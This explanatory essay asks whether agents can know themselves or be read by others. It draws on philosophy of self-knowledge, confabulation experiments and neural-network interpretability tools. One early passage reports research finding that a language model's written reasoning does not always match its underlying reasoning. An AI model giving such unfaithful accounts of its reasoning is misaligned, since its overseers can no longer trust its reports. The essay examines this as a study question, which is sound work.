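# Whether an Agent Can Be Fully Transparent to Itself or to Others, and What This Means for Interpreting AI Models

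## What transparency, legibility and mastery mean

In the broadest sense, an agent is transparent when the agent itself or an outside observer can find out what is going on inside it and why it acts as it does. Philosophers have argued about an agent's view of itself since at least Descartes, mostly under the heading of self-knowledge. The observer's view has become a practical matter with artificial neural networks, because their builders can copy every number inside a system and still be unable to explain its answers.

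### One question put to two agents

In one of the experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, people chose among several identical products and then explained their choice. They mentioned quality, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), a product's position relative to the others apparently drove their preference.

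Suppose that a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) receives four identical product descriptions, picks the last, and, when asked why, says it looked best made. Its explanation may be no more reliable than the shopper's. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite work at Anthropic suggesting that this written reasoning does not always match the model's underlying reasoning.

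Both cases raise the question of what an agent can know about itself. The shopper presumably knows which product she prefers but is wrong about why. Wilson later made a roughly similar distinction, conceding in 2002 that people do have special access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious. Self-transparency is an agent's complete and accurate knowledge of its own states and of what causes its behaviour, so it would have to include the unconscious causes too.

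The experimenters understood something about the shoppers that the shoppers themselves missed. They didn't need to look inside anyone's head, because they had laid out the products. With the language model, they could also stop the computation, read every number, and run it again with the list in a different order. Whether that amounts to reading the model is a question about its legibility, the degree to which an observer can read an agent's states, reasons and plans in terms the observer understands. An agent can be legible to others on a point where it is opaque to itself, as the shoppers were.

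### Four things called transparency

The literature uses "transparency" for at least four different things, and some of them pull in opposite directions.

The oldest of these ideas is complete self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits it into two claims. A person is infallible about her mental states if she cannot be mistaken in thinking she is in one, and omniscient about them if being in a state guarantees that she knows she is in it. Suppose Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist wrongly tells her that she doesn't, and she believes him. She now has a false belief about her own attitude, which counts against infallibility, and she doesn't know that she trusts her mother, which counts against omniscience. Few if any philosophers today defend either claim for all mental states. Many more accept the weaker view that self-knowledge is more secure than knowledge of the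 outside world.

Other philosophers, including Gareth Evans and Richard Moran, use "transparency" to mean a method of finding out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, someone who wants to know whether she expects a third world war thinks about the state of the world rather than looking inward.

Another sense of the term is the transparency of experience, an idea that goes back to G. E. Moore. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011) explains it with a blue mug. If you try to inspect your experience of the mug, rather than the mug itself, you seem to find only the mug and its blueness again. The experience shows its object and, for that reason, does not show itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger puts this feature at the centre of his theory of the self. So, depending on the writer, "a mind fully transparent to itself" might describe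 a mind that misses nothing about its own workings or one that cannot see them at all.

Engineers and regulators usually use "transparency" to mean openness to inspection, which can itself mean different things. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model works or how it produced an output, and "transparency" for questions about the institutions around it: who designed it, how they tested it, and who governs it. A company could publish all its testing records without making the model any easier to understand. Mittelstadt also notes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The observer may lack access to its internals, which disclosure would fix, or may have full access and still find them too complex to interpret.

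### Luminosity and privileged access

The philosopher Timothy Williamson's term "luminous" helps describe how much an agent knows about itself. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are. Someone can be in a position to know something without knowing it. For example, a person absorbed in a film may not notice a mild ache that a moment's attention would reveal, and the ache could still be luminous. If a condition is not luminous, then in at least some cases an agent can be in it and be unable to find that out, however much attention they pay.

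Privileged access concerns how the knowledge is acquired. In his half of Byrne and Boyle, Alex Byrne separates two features that often occur together. He reserves the word "privileged" for the first, which is that beliefs about one's own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than beliefs about other people's. He calls the second "peculiar" access, which is having a way of knowing one's own states that doesn't work on anyone else's. Byrne holds that neither entails the other. On Gilbert Ryle's view, access could be privileged without being peculiar, because he thought people know themselves a little better than others know them mostly because they are always present to watch their own behaviour.

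When the agent is a machine, "privileged access" most usefully means a private method of knowing its own states. The test is whether the agent has a way of knowing its states that an outsider with all the same behavioural evidence lacks. A language model that predicts its own answers correctly because its training text contained many descriptions of language models does not pass, since a well-read outsider could do the same. Passing would not make the agent's states luminous, because it might have private access to only a few of them, some of the time.

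### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, such as those in physics and chemistry, whose steps are too many and too fast for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

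Because the definition is relative to an agent X, a process can be opaque to one agent and clear to another. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps that lead to a language model's output as they happen. The model also lacks luminosity about its own machinery, so it cannot simply tell them what the steps were. Being unable to follow the steps as they happen is a limited problem, since even a pocket calculator works too fast to watch, and one can check its sums afterwards. Schliesser also makes the stronger claim that it is doubtful whether anyone can always reconstruct a language model's steps even after the fact.

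The weak spot in Humphreys' definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it causes trouble however the process is divided into steps. If the steps are large, there are few of them, so a scientist may well know them all and the process is not opaque. If each step is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know *and understand* why its outcomes arise. This seems the better definition for neural networks because it makes opacity a matter of degree and allows that somebody could know every step and still not understand. It still defines opacity by what humans find difficult, whereas Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity of simulations and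 machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations.

### Inside one network

A neural network can be trained to sort microscope photographs of fossil pollen by species. Each photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each unit, or "neuron", multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer of units. The last layer produces a score for each species. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled photographs to reduce the network's errors. The numbers that the units compute for a given photograph are the *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change from one photograph to the next. A language model works similarly on fragments of words, and its final scores are for the possible next fragments.

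A tiny network can be completely understood from its weights and thresholds. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with both weights set to 1, and outputs 1 only if the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. It computes AND, because the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR.

The pollen network is different, and Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* helps explain why. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a system carries out. The team behind the pollen network wrote its learning algorithm but does not know the rule the network learned for telling pine from oak. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. The team has some of this, since with the weights and a photograph it could trace every neuron's response,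 layer by layer, to the final answer. *Run* transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data. Creel's example is the cosmic rays that flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their measurements, an error that no study of the algorithm or the code would reveal. The pollen team might have a more ordinary problem, such as a batch of oak photographs that all carry the same scale bar in the corner.

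Creel holds that a system can have any one of the three without the others. For example, tracing the pollen network would give the answer for this photograph, but it wouldn't explain why the network gets photographs right in general or how much each neuron contributed. Tracing more photographs wouldn't fill these gaps, because there is no end of possible inputs. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would give you "a mountain of computer tape", and you would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence in it. Even with complete data, someone would have to supply the concept of temperature and the rule for deriving it from the molecules.

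Interpretability research is largely a search for such concepts in networks. Its basic unit is the *feature*, a property (such as "this passage is in French") that corresponds to some pattern in the activations. The pattern is often spread over many neurons, and one neuron often takes part in many patterns, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. Three tools matter most.

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. They might collect a network's activations on a thousand true and a thousand false sentences and see whether the probe can learn to tell the two sets apart. If it can, the information is there. The network may or may not use it.
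- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of candidate features. It finds the dictionary by itself, and people (or other models) then label the items by looking at the inputs that set them off.
- An *intervention* changes an internal state, for instance by deleting a pattern or adding one, to see what changes downstream. This is the most direct of the three as a test of what causes what.

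### How much, and for what purpose

Full transparency would mean knowing everything relevant about an agent. Partial transparency means knowing enough for some purpose, and Creel recommends seeking it where full transparency is out of reach. For example, a physicist looking for flipped bits needs to know how the program actually ran on the machine, which Creel calls run transparency, but doesn't need a theory of the algorithm.

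Practical limits also differ from limits in principle. A large language model may have a hundred billion weights and use most of them for every word fragment it writes. A person could do any one of the multiplications involved, but at one per second, without sleep, she would need more than three thousand years per fragment. Humphreys objects to arguments that start "in principle one could check it" because they are true but often irrelevant. A limit in principle would be worse, because neither more time nor faster computers would remove it. Some philosophers suspect that an agent's knowledge of itself has such a limit.

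Policy documents mostly call for something between the two extremes. The companion report by Bengio and colleagues lists legibility among ten principles for managing AI agents (here, systems that act through tools with little supervision). It defines legibility as the capacity to represent how the agent reaches decisions, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and outsiders whom the decisions affect. The report contrasts this with auditability, which requires only that people can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log that nobody can understand would make an agent auditable but not legible. The definition of legibility is incomplete, because an accessible representation can still be wrong, like the shopper's remark about quality. A legible account also has to be *faithful*, meaning that it matches the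 process that produced the behaviour.

Even a faithful account of an agent may not give control over it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in *New Media & Society*, criticises the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. *Mastery* here means the reliable power to predict an agent's behaviour and to change it as intended, in new situations as well as familiar ones. A meteorologist may understand a storm very well without being able to change its course. It is also possible to have a fair amount of mastery without knowing the underlying mechanism, as a good rider does over a horse while knowing nothing about its neurons.

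### The positions and the disputes

The field is divided among four positions. The first is that minds know themselves directly, and the second is that they are largely hidden from themselves. The third is that a well-placed observer could read an agent in full, perhaps through what David Chalmers calls a thought log, a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes. The fourth is that full transparency is the wrong goal. The disagreement comes down to five questions: whether a system can contain a complete account of itself, whether an explanation can be short and still accurate about a whole model, whether current tools show what a model represents, whether language models can report their own states, and whether explaining an agent gives mastery over it.

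## The case that a mind knows itself directly

If a friend tells you she thinks there is beer in the fridge, you might ask why she thinks so, but it would be strange to ask how she knows that she thinks it. Edward Mark uses this example in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA, to show how readily people accept one another's word about their own minds. Philosophers who hold that a mind knows itself directly believe this trust is justified. Some argue from the nature of awareness, others from the way a person arrives at a belief.

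### Descartes and the evil genius

René Descartes gave the best-known defence of this view. In his *Meditations* (1641), he imagined an evil genius who uses complete power over his thoughts to deceive him. The genius could make him wrong about the sky, or even about having hands, but Descartes must be thinking to be deceived. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while he attends carefully to his own thoughts, his evidence that he is thinking cannot mislead him, and he can conclude that he exists.

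This certainty covers only a thought that he is having and attending to now. He may have other thoughts that he hasn't noticed. The claim that the mind is aware of everything in it is much stronger. It amounts to saying that all mental states are luminous, which Barz (2019), in *The puzzle of transparency and how to solve it*, describes as the traditional "Cartesian" claim. Descartes came close to making this claim when he told his critic Antoine Arnauld that the mind is always aware of its thoughts while it has them, though not always of its powers. The evil genius argument doesn't depend on this stronger claim, which Timothy Williamson has disputed by arguing that hardly any condition is luminous.

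Some defenders of the weaker view, that self-knowledge is merely more secure than perception, argue that it has fewer sources of error. When you see a tree, light and your eyes come between you and the tree, and either can mislead you. If nothing comes between you and a headache you are attending to, those errors cannot arise. This explanation works well for sensations but is less convincing for beliefs, which people keep while they are asleep or thinking about something else.

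### The lamp and the knife

About a thousand years before Descartes, Buddhist philosophers in India debated a bolder idea, *svasaṃvedana* or reflexive awareness. On this view, every awareness of an object is also aware of itself, without a separate thought about that awareness. Its early defenders compared awareness to a lamp, which lights up both the room and itself.

Dignāga's classic defence of the doctrine is based on how memory works. Someone who remembers a sunset can also remember seeing it. If people remember only what they have experienced, that person must have experienced the seeing at the time.

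His follower Dharmakīrti added an argument from regress. If your awareness of a blue pot were not aware of itself, you would need a second awareness to reveal it, a third to reveal the second, and so on, and none of them would ever be revealed. Dharmakīrti also held that you cannot perceive an object without perceiving your cognition of it, so you would never see the pot either. Since you do see it, at least one awareness must reveal itself, and there is no reason to deny that the first one does.

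The argument's weak point is its premise that you must perceive your cognition to perceive the pot. The rival Sarvāstivāda school held that a moment of mind can know only an earlier moment, never itself. On that view, you may see the pot without noticing that you see it, and notice a moment later if you look back. The series stops whenever you stop looking back. The Tibetan philosopher Mipham (1846–1912) thought it absurd to deny reflexive awareness altogether, because people would then have to infer that they have minds, just as they infer that others do. But Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves mostly by watching their own behaviour, so he would have found this less absurd.

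The most famous objection comes from Śāntideva, of the Madhyamaka school, who argued that a mind can no more see itself than a knife can cut itself. Kamalaśīla, an eighth-century defender of the doctrine, answered this kind of objection by denying that cognition apprehends itself in the way it apprehends a pot. He held that it "shines" by its very nature, as light does. A knife would have to act on itself to cut itself, but light is bright without acting on itself. This seems a good answer to Śāntideva, but it also shows how little self-knowledge the doctrine implies. A person with reflexive awareness knows that she is seeing blue, but she doesn't thereby know anything about how her eyes and brain produced the experience.

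### Looking at the world instead

Other philosophers start from Gareth Evans' observation that you find out whether you expect a third world war by thinking about armies and alliances. *Self-knowledge and the Limits of Transparency* (Way, 2007) quotes Dorit Bar-On, who extends this observation to other attitudes. You can say how you feel about a coming holiday by considering whether it is likely to be fun.

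This method requires only the ability to think about things like wars and holidays, not a special faculty for observing your own mind. It is also private in the relevant sense, because you may learn what you believe about a war by assessing eastern Europe, but you learn almost nothing that way about what your neighbour believes.

But it is puzzling that the method works. Wolfgang Barz, a philosopher in Frankfurt, gives the example of judging that Toronto is in Ontario. The city's location doesn't entail that Barz has any belief about it, and no law of nature makes it likely that he does. Why, then, is it reasonable for him to go from "Toronto is in Ontario" to "I believe that Toronto is in Ontario"? A philosopher who accepts an inner sense can answer that Barz observes the judgement taking place in his mind. Evans' followers have given up that answer and need another.

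### Moran on making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that I know what I believe because it is up to me to settle it. He distinguishes questions people answer by discovery from questions they answer by decision. In Mark's illustration, a guest at a dinner party has to find out what she will be eating, while a customer with a menu decides. According to Moran, "Do I believe there will be a war?" is normally more like the customer's question. I treat it as the question of what *to* believe, and answer it by weighing the evidence about war. Once I have concluded that there will be one, I don't need to check whether I believe it. If I thought my reasoning might not settle my beliefs, there would be little point in reasoning.

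One objection is that people usually know what they believe without deliberating. In his half of Byrne and Boyle, Alex Byrne points out that he made up his mind long ago about where Obama was born, so he knows he believes it was Hawaii just by recalling that Obama was born there. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, also objects that the method may create a belief instead of revealing one. If you ask someone who has never thought about a third world war whether she believes one is coming, she may consider the evidence, conclude that it is, and report a belief she didn't have when you asked.

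Barz suggests a repair from Nishi Shah and David Velleman. You ask yourself the question and, without reasoning about it, notice what you are spontaneously inclined to answer. This makes the answer more likely to reflect a belief you already had. But it also gives up what was distinctive in Moran's account, because you are now waiting to see what your mind produces.

Moran could reply that the objections treat his account as a theory of detection. As Gertler reads him, his main concern is that people have authority over their beliefs and are therefore responsible for fitting them to the evidence. This plausibly explains why "I believe there will be a war" commits the speaker to something, but Moran still has to explain why such a statement amounts to knowledge. He appeals to an entitlement that comes with being a rational agent, but Mark complains that Moran doesn't work this out in any detail.

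### Byrne's inference and Boyle's charge

Byrne thinks the step from world to mind is an inference. A person starts from a statement about the world, *p*, and infers "I believe that *p*." Byrne admits that this looks like terrible reasoning. Suppose a fortune-teller says that I will meet a beautiful stranger, and I believe her, but my belief is groundless and false. I can still know that I have the belief, and it is hard to see how I could have learned this by inference from a groundless falsehood.

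Byrne answers that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. So whoever infers "I believe that *p*" from *p* does believe that *p*, and the conclusion is true even when *p* is false. (Strictly, she might lose the belief in the instant between premise and conclusion, but Byrne thinks we can ignore this.) He calls the inference "strongly self-verifying". Its conclusions are also normally *safe*, meaning they could not easily have been false. This explains why people are more reliable about their own beliefs than about other people's, and why the method is private, since I would often be wrong if I inferred "André believes that *p*" from *p*.

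Matthew Boyle replied in *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011) that Byrne depicts people as drawing "a mad inference", since the truth of *p* is no evidence that I believe it. This objection leads to the following dilemma.

1. Someone believes that she believes Toronto is in Ontario. What is her ground for the belief about herself?
2. It must be either the fact about Toronto or the fact that she has judged Toronto to be in Ontario.
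3. If it is the fact about Toronto, it doesn't support her conclusion, and a moment's thought would tell her so.
4. If it is the fact that she has made the judgement, she already knows her own mind, and Byrne has assumed what he set out to explain.

Byrne accepts that her ground is the fact about Toronto but denies that this rules out knowledge. According to a review of his 2018 book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concedes that such beliefs typically lack adequate evidence but argues that they are knowledge because they are safe. Someone who notices the lack of evidence need not lose her knowledge, since she can also see that the inference is of a kind that leads to knowledge. Byrne also argues that, because he is describing what people already do and not recommending a new method, the method deserves the benefit of the doubt until someone shows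 that it cannot yield knowledge.

Barz is not satisfied, and compares Byrne's thinker to a clairvoyant, from an example by Laurence BonJour, who is reliably right about distant events but has no idea that he has this power. His beliefs are true, but from his own point of view they come out of nowhere. You could help the clairvoyant by telling him that his method is reliable. The same help is no use to Byrne's thinker. To recognise that she is using his method on this occasion, she has to know that she has judged that *p*, and that is the knowledge Byrne wanted to explain. (Barz's own solution is that judging is like silently asserting a sentence. Because she understands what she has just asserted and has no reason to think herself insincere, she is justified in concluding that she believes it.)

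So the dispute depends on whether a person who knows something must be able to see why it is reasonable to believe it. If reliability is enough, calling the inference "mad" shouldn't worry Byrne much. A potentially more serious objection is that the inference might not be reliable. Vidal (2019) describes a self-deceived person who follows Byrne's rule and comes to believe that she believes that *p* without ever believing that *p*. Byrne would presumably answer that she never really used *p* as a premise, so she didn't follow the rule. That would protect the guarantee that following the rule produces a true belief, but she might then be unable to tell whether she had followed it.

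### Boyle's alternative

On Boyle's own account, believing something and knowing that you believe it are two aspects of a single state, with no inference between them. You are tacitly aware of the belief all along, and when someone asks, you *reflect*, which makes the awareness explicit. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* points out that this awareness doesn't require the concept of belief. In his 2024 book *Transparency and Reflection*, Boyle develops the idea using Jean-Paul Sartre's notion of a consciousness that accompanies every awareness of an object without making itself a further object. This is close to Dignāga's reflexive awareness, though Boyle attributes it only to rational animals.

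Byrne (2025), in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, compares mental states to panes of glass. On his own view the panes are perfectly clear, while on Boyle's they are like real windows, which people look through while remaining dimly aware of the glass. Byrne questions whether Boyle has shown that anyone is aware of the glass. Suppose I have decided to go shopping. I think "I am going to go shopping", plan a walk to the bus stop, and have in mind the shoes I need. I would think and plan differently if I merely predicted that my wife would force me to go. Boyle takes this difference to show that I am implicitly aware of my intention. Byrne replies that it shows only that I *have* the intention. I may be able to become aware of it, but that does not make me implicitly aware of it already, just as an acorn can become an oak but is in no sense already a tree.

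Boyle himself raises another difficulty. If the tacit awareness is rich enough to justify what I say on reflection, reflection seems to have little left to do, but if it is thinner, it may not justify what I say. Byrne's account seems more economical at present, though Boyle's better explains why "I believe that *p*" doesn't feel like a leap, provided that the tacit awareness exists. Barz doubts that it always does, since he seems to form many of his own beliefs absent-mindedly.

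### How far the method reaches

Byrne believes that the same kind of inference explains nearly all self-knowledge. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), which discusses his 2018 book, lists perception, sensation, desire, intention, emotion, memory, imagination and thought alongside belief. On his account, I learn that I am in pain by attending to my elbow, and that I want to go to a concert by considering its merits. He also argues empirically that if each kind of state had its own mechanism, we should find people who have lost one and kept the rest, such as people who know their own beliefs normally but have to work out their desires from their behaviour. There don't seem to be any such people.

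Intentions are a hard case. Way considers the view, which he finds in Moran, that I learn what I intend by asking what *to* intend. This works only if the reasons favour one answer. In an example Way borrows from Michael Bratman, a driver can reach San Francisco equally well by route 101 or route 208. He picks the 101 and knows straight away that he intends to take it. But he could not have learned this by asking which route to take, because the reasons support the 208 just as well. Such cases are common, since people often choose between options that are equally good or impossible to rank. They are rarer for beliefs. Someone with equal reason to think the number of students on campus is odd as to think it is even should believe neither, and the method correctly leads her to conclude that she believes neither.

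Byrne's account of intention escapes this objection. He thinks the driver infers "I intend to take the 101" from "I will take the 101", which is possible even when the routes are evenly matched. But a marathon runner may know that she will wear down her shoes without intending to. Byrne replies that people don't draw the inference when they think their belief about the future rests on evidence, as hers does. As in the dispute about belief, Boyle objects that "I will" justifies the conclusion only when it expresses a decision, so the thinker must already have some awareness of her intention.

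A different problem arises when a person's attitudes conflict with her judgement. I may intend to have another drink while knowing that I shouldn't, so asking what I should intend gives the wrong answer about what I do intend. Moran responds that people lack first-person authority over such attitudes. The same problem arises with recalcitrant beliefs, such as the superstitions and ingrained prejudices Barz mentions. A man who considers whether women make good surgeons may honestly conclude that they do, report that he believes it, and still ask for a male surgeon every time. Gertler argues that the method doesn't yield knowledge of dispositional beliefs at all, and Mark concludes that it reveals beliefs only in the sense of commitments. The man's report may be correct in that sense, but he can't learn from it how he is disposed to act.

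Moods and habits are also difficult cases. Someone who is irritable for no particular reason has no obvious object to consider, and may just find everything annoying. A person also can't learn whether she bites her nails by considering whether nail-biting is a good idea.

Even when the method correctly identifies a belief, it doesn't reveal how the person came to have it. If I think about why there might be a war, I will find reasons for expecting one. They may be good reasons, but they may not have caused my belief, which I could have picked up from my father when I was ten. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were in this position, and thinking more about the product's merits would not have corrected them.

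Boyle distinguishes knowing oneself as an agent from knowing oneself as a patient, someone to whom things happen. The case for direct knowledge is strongest for the first kind. A person who has considered a question can say with authority what she thinks about it or has decided to do, and others are usually right to take her word for it. But to find out what produced her attitudes, including the ones she never considered, she needs the same kinds of evidence as anyone else.

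## The case that agents are largely hidden from themselves

Most philosophers who think people know their own minds directly admit that people have no special knowledge of what caused their attitudes. Their opponents think people are ignorant of much more. Some argue that a person does not always know whether she feels cold, and in psychology experiments, people have confidently explained choices they had not made.

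### Slowly ceasing to feel cold

Timothy Williamson argues against luminosity, the idea that anyone in a certain condition is always in a position to know that they are in it. He first published the argument in *Cognitive Homelessness* (1996) and expanded it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His main example is feeling cold, because if any condition is luminous, that one should be.

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends only to whether she feels cold. We can divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, from t₀ at dawn to tₙ at noon. If the morning lasts six hours, n is about 21.6 million. The change from one moment to the next is far too small for her to notice. The argument has two main premises.

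- *Luminosity:* if she feels cold at tᵢ, she can know at tᵢ that she feels cold. Since she is paying full attention, she does know it.
- *Safety:* if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, she still feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.

She feels cold at t₀. By the first premise she knows this at t₀, so by the second she feels cold at t₁. The same reasoning applies at each later time, so she feels cold at tₙ. But tₙ is noon, when she feels hot. At least one premise must be false, and Williamson concludes that it is luminosity.

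The safety premise comes from the idea that a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been false. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining. Unknown to her, a prankster has put a screen outside that shows rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. The woman is in a similar position in her last millisecond of feeling cold. She is right that she feels cold, but a millisecond later she will feel almost exactly the same and may well believe the same thing, wrongly.

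The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain ends up counting as a heap. The matching premise here would be "if she feels cold at tᵢ, she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁." Williamson's premise instead starts from her *knowing* that she feels cold at tᵢ. Srinivasan points out that the argument doesn't depend on "cold" being vague, and would work even if feeling cold meant having at least 100 units of some sensation.

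### Whether belief can keep step with feeling

Berker gives the main reply in *Luminosity Regained*. The idea about knowledge rules out only false *beliefs* in similar situations. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she never has a false belief, and her last true one may be safe. To exclude this, Williamson could assume that if she believes she feels cold at one moment, she still believes it at the next. But that assumption really is like the heap puzzle, since it implies that at noon she still believes she feels cold.

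Berker adds that many defenders of luminosity would expect the belief and the feeling to end together, because they think the two are tied. On their view, someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold will believe that she does only if it is true. The tie could exist because the same brain state is both the feeling and the belief, a suggestion Berker takes from Brian Weatherson. In *Luminous Margins* (2004), Weatherson also argues that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety rule. Berker argues that Williamson can't just assume there is no tie, since that is a large part of what the two sides disagree about, but he doesn't try to prove that there is one.

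Srinivasan defends Williamson in two stages. In the first, she supposes there is no such tie. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. For example, someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot will be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So even if the woman happens to stop believing that she feels cold at exactly the right moment, she could easily have gone on believing it a millisecond longer.

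In the second stage, Srinivasan grants the tie but considers how confident the woman is. Suppose that believing something requires 70% confidence. The woman might be 70% confident that she feels cold in the last millisecond in which she does, and 69% confident in the next, when she no longer does. Srinivasan thinks that almost believing a nearby falsehood also prevents knowledge. She imagines Mirra, who sees two rows of what look like barns. Mirra is 70% confident that the first row is made up of barns, which it is, and 69% confident about the second, which is fake. Because 69% falls short of belief, all her beliefs are true, but it seems odd to say that she knows the first row to be barns.

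Berker considers this standard too strict, because a belief that starts and stops exactly when the feeling does seems as reliable as a belief could be. Much depends on whether Mirra knows, and it doesn't seem unreasonable to say that she does, though only just. If so, sensations that have the tie Berker describes could still be luminous. Such a tie is much less plausible for attitudes like trusting one's mother, since a therapist can mislead someone about these for years.

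Even if Williamson is right, he establishes ignorance only near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. The woman can still know at dawn that she is freezing. In a passage quoted on an MIT OpenCourseWare course sheet, Williamson accepts that we can know a great deal but says that "almost nothing is inherently accessible" to our knowledge. If his argument is sound, we have no guarantee that we can always know our own mental states. Psychologists would have to find out how often people are wrong about themselves.

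### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. Almost everyone denied that position could have mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying to test whether the smell of the stockings made a difference.

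In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide", and it did. Across eight cues, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

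People also reported influences that weren't there. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for the cause of a response consider what would plausibly cause a response like that, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking up the cause in memory. This gives the right answer when the real cause is obvious, but even then it isn't direct knowledge. The best evidence for this explanation is that outsiders make the same mistakes. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read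 it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect. If people explain their own reactions just as a stranger would, they don't seem to be using any information that a stranger lacks.

The experiments have several weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The stimulus the researchers varied may also not have been the main cause. In the detergent experiment, for example, the cues doubled the rate of expected answers, so about half of the students who gave one would probably have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could have been the correct explanation. The researchers also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better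 than their subjects' reports.

Later critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of Nisbett's other studies with different statistics and found evidence that its subjects did have some access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who appeal to the stockings have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. This objection has some force, because a shopper might be able to say what she was thinking as she compared the stockings, and she may have judged the last pair to be better made. The tendency to favour items on the right is a fact about a crowd of shoppers, which she couldn't have discovered by examining her own thoughts.

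### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but say that no programme of experiments had followed it up. In 2005 they had published a method that could show when a particular person was giving a false explanation, which Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment could not do.

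In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen. The researchers called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

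The participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and let anyone who had become suspicious pick out faces that might have been switched. Even counting the switches identified this way, participants caught no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if somebody had switched the photographs.

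People explained these switched choices about as confidently, emotionally and specifically as their real ones. Some explanations must have been *confabulations*, sincere but invented accounts, because they mentioned something that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to link to either face.

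People seem to miss the switches even when they look at the pictures. In an earlier version on a computer, an eye-tracker confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, and they still missed 63% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues think most people would have caught the switches if they had been told to look out for them, but argue that the relaxed setting is closer to ordinary life, where people rarely need to check that they got what they chose.

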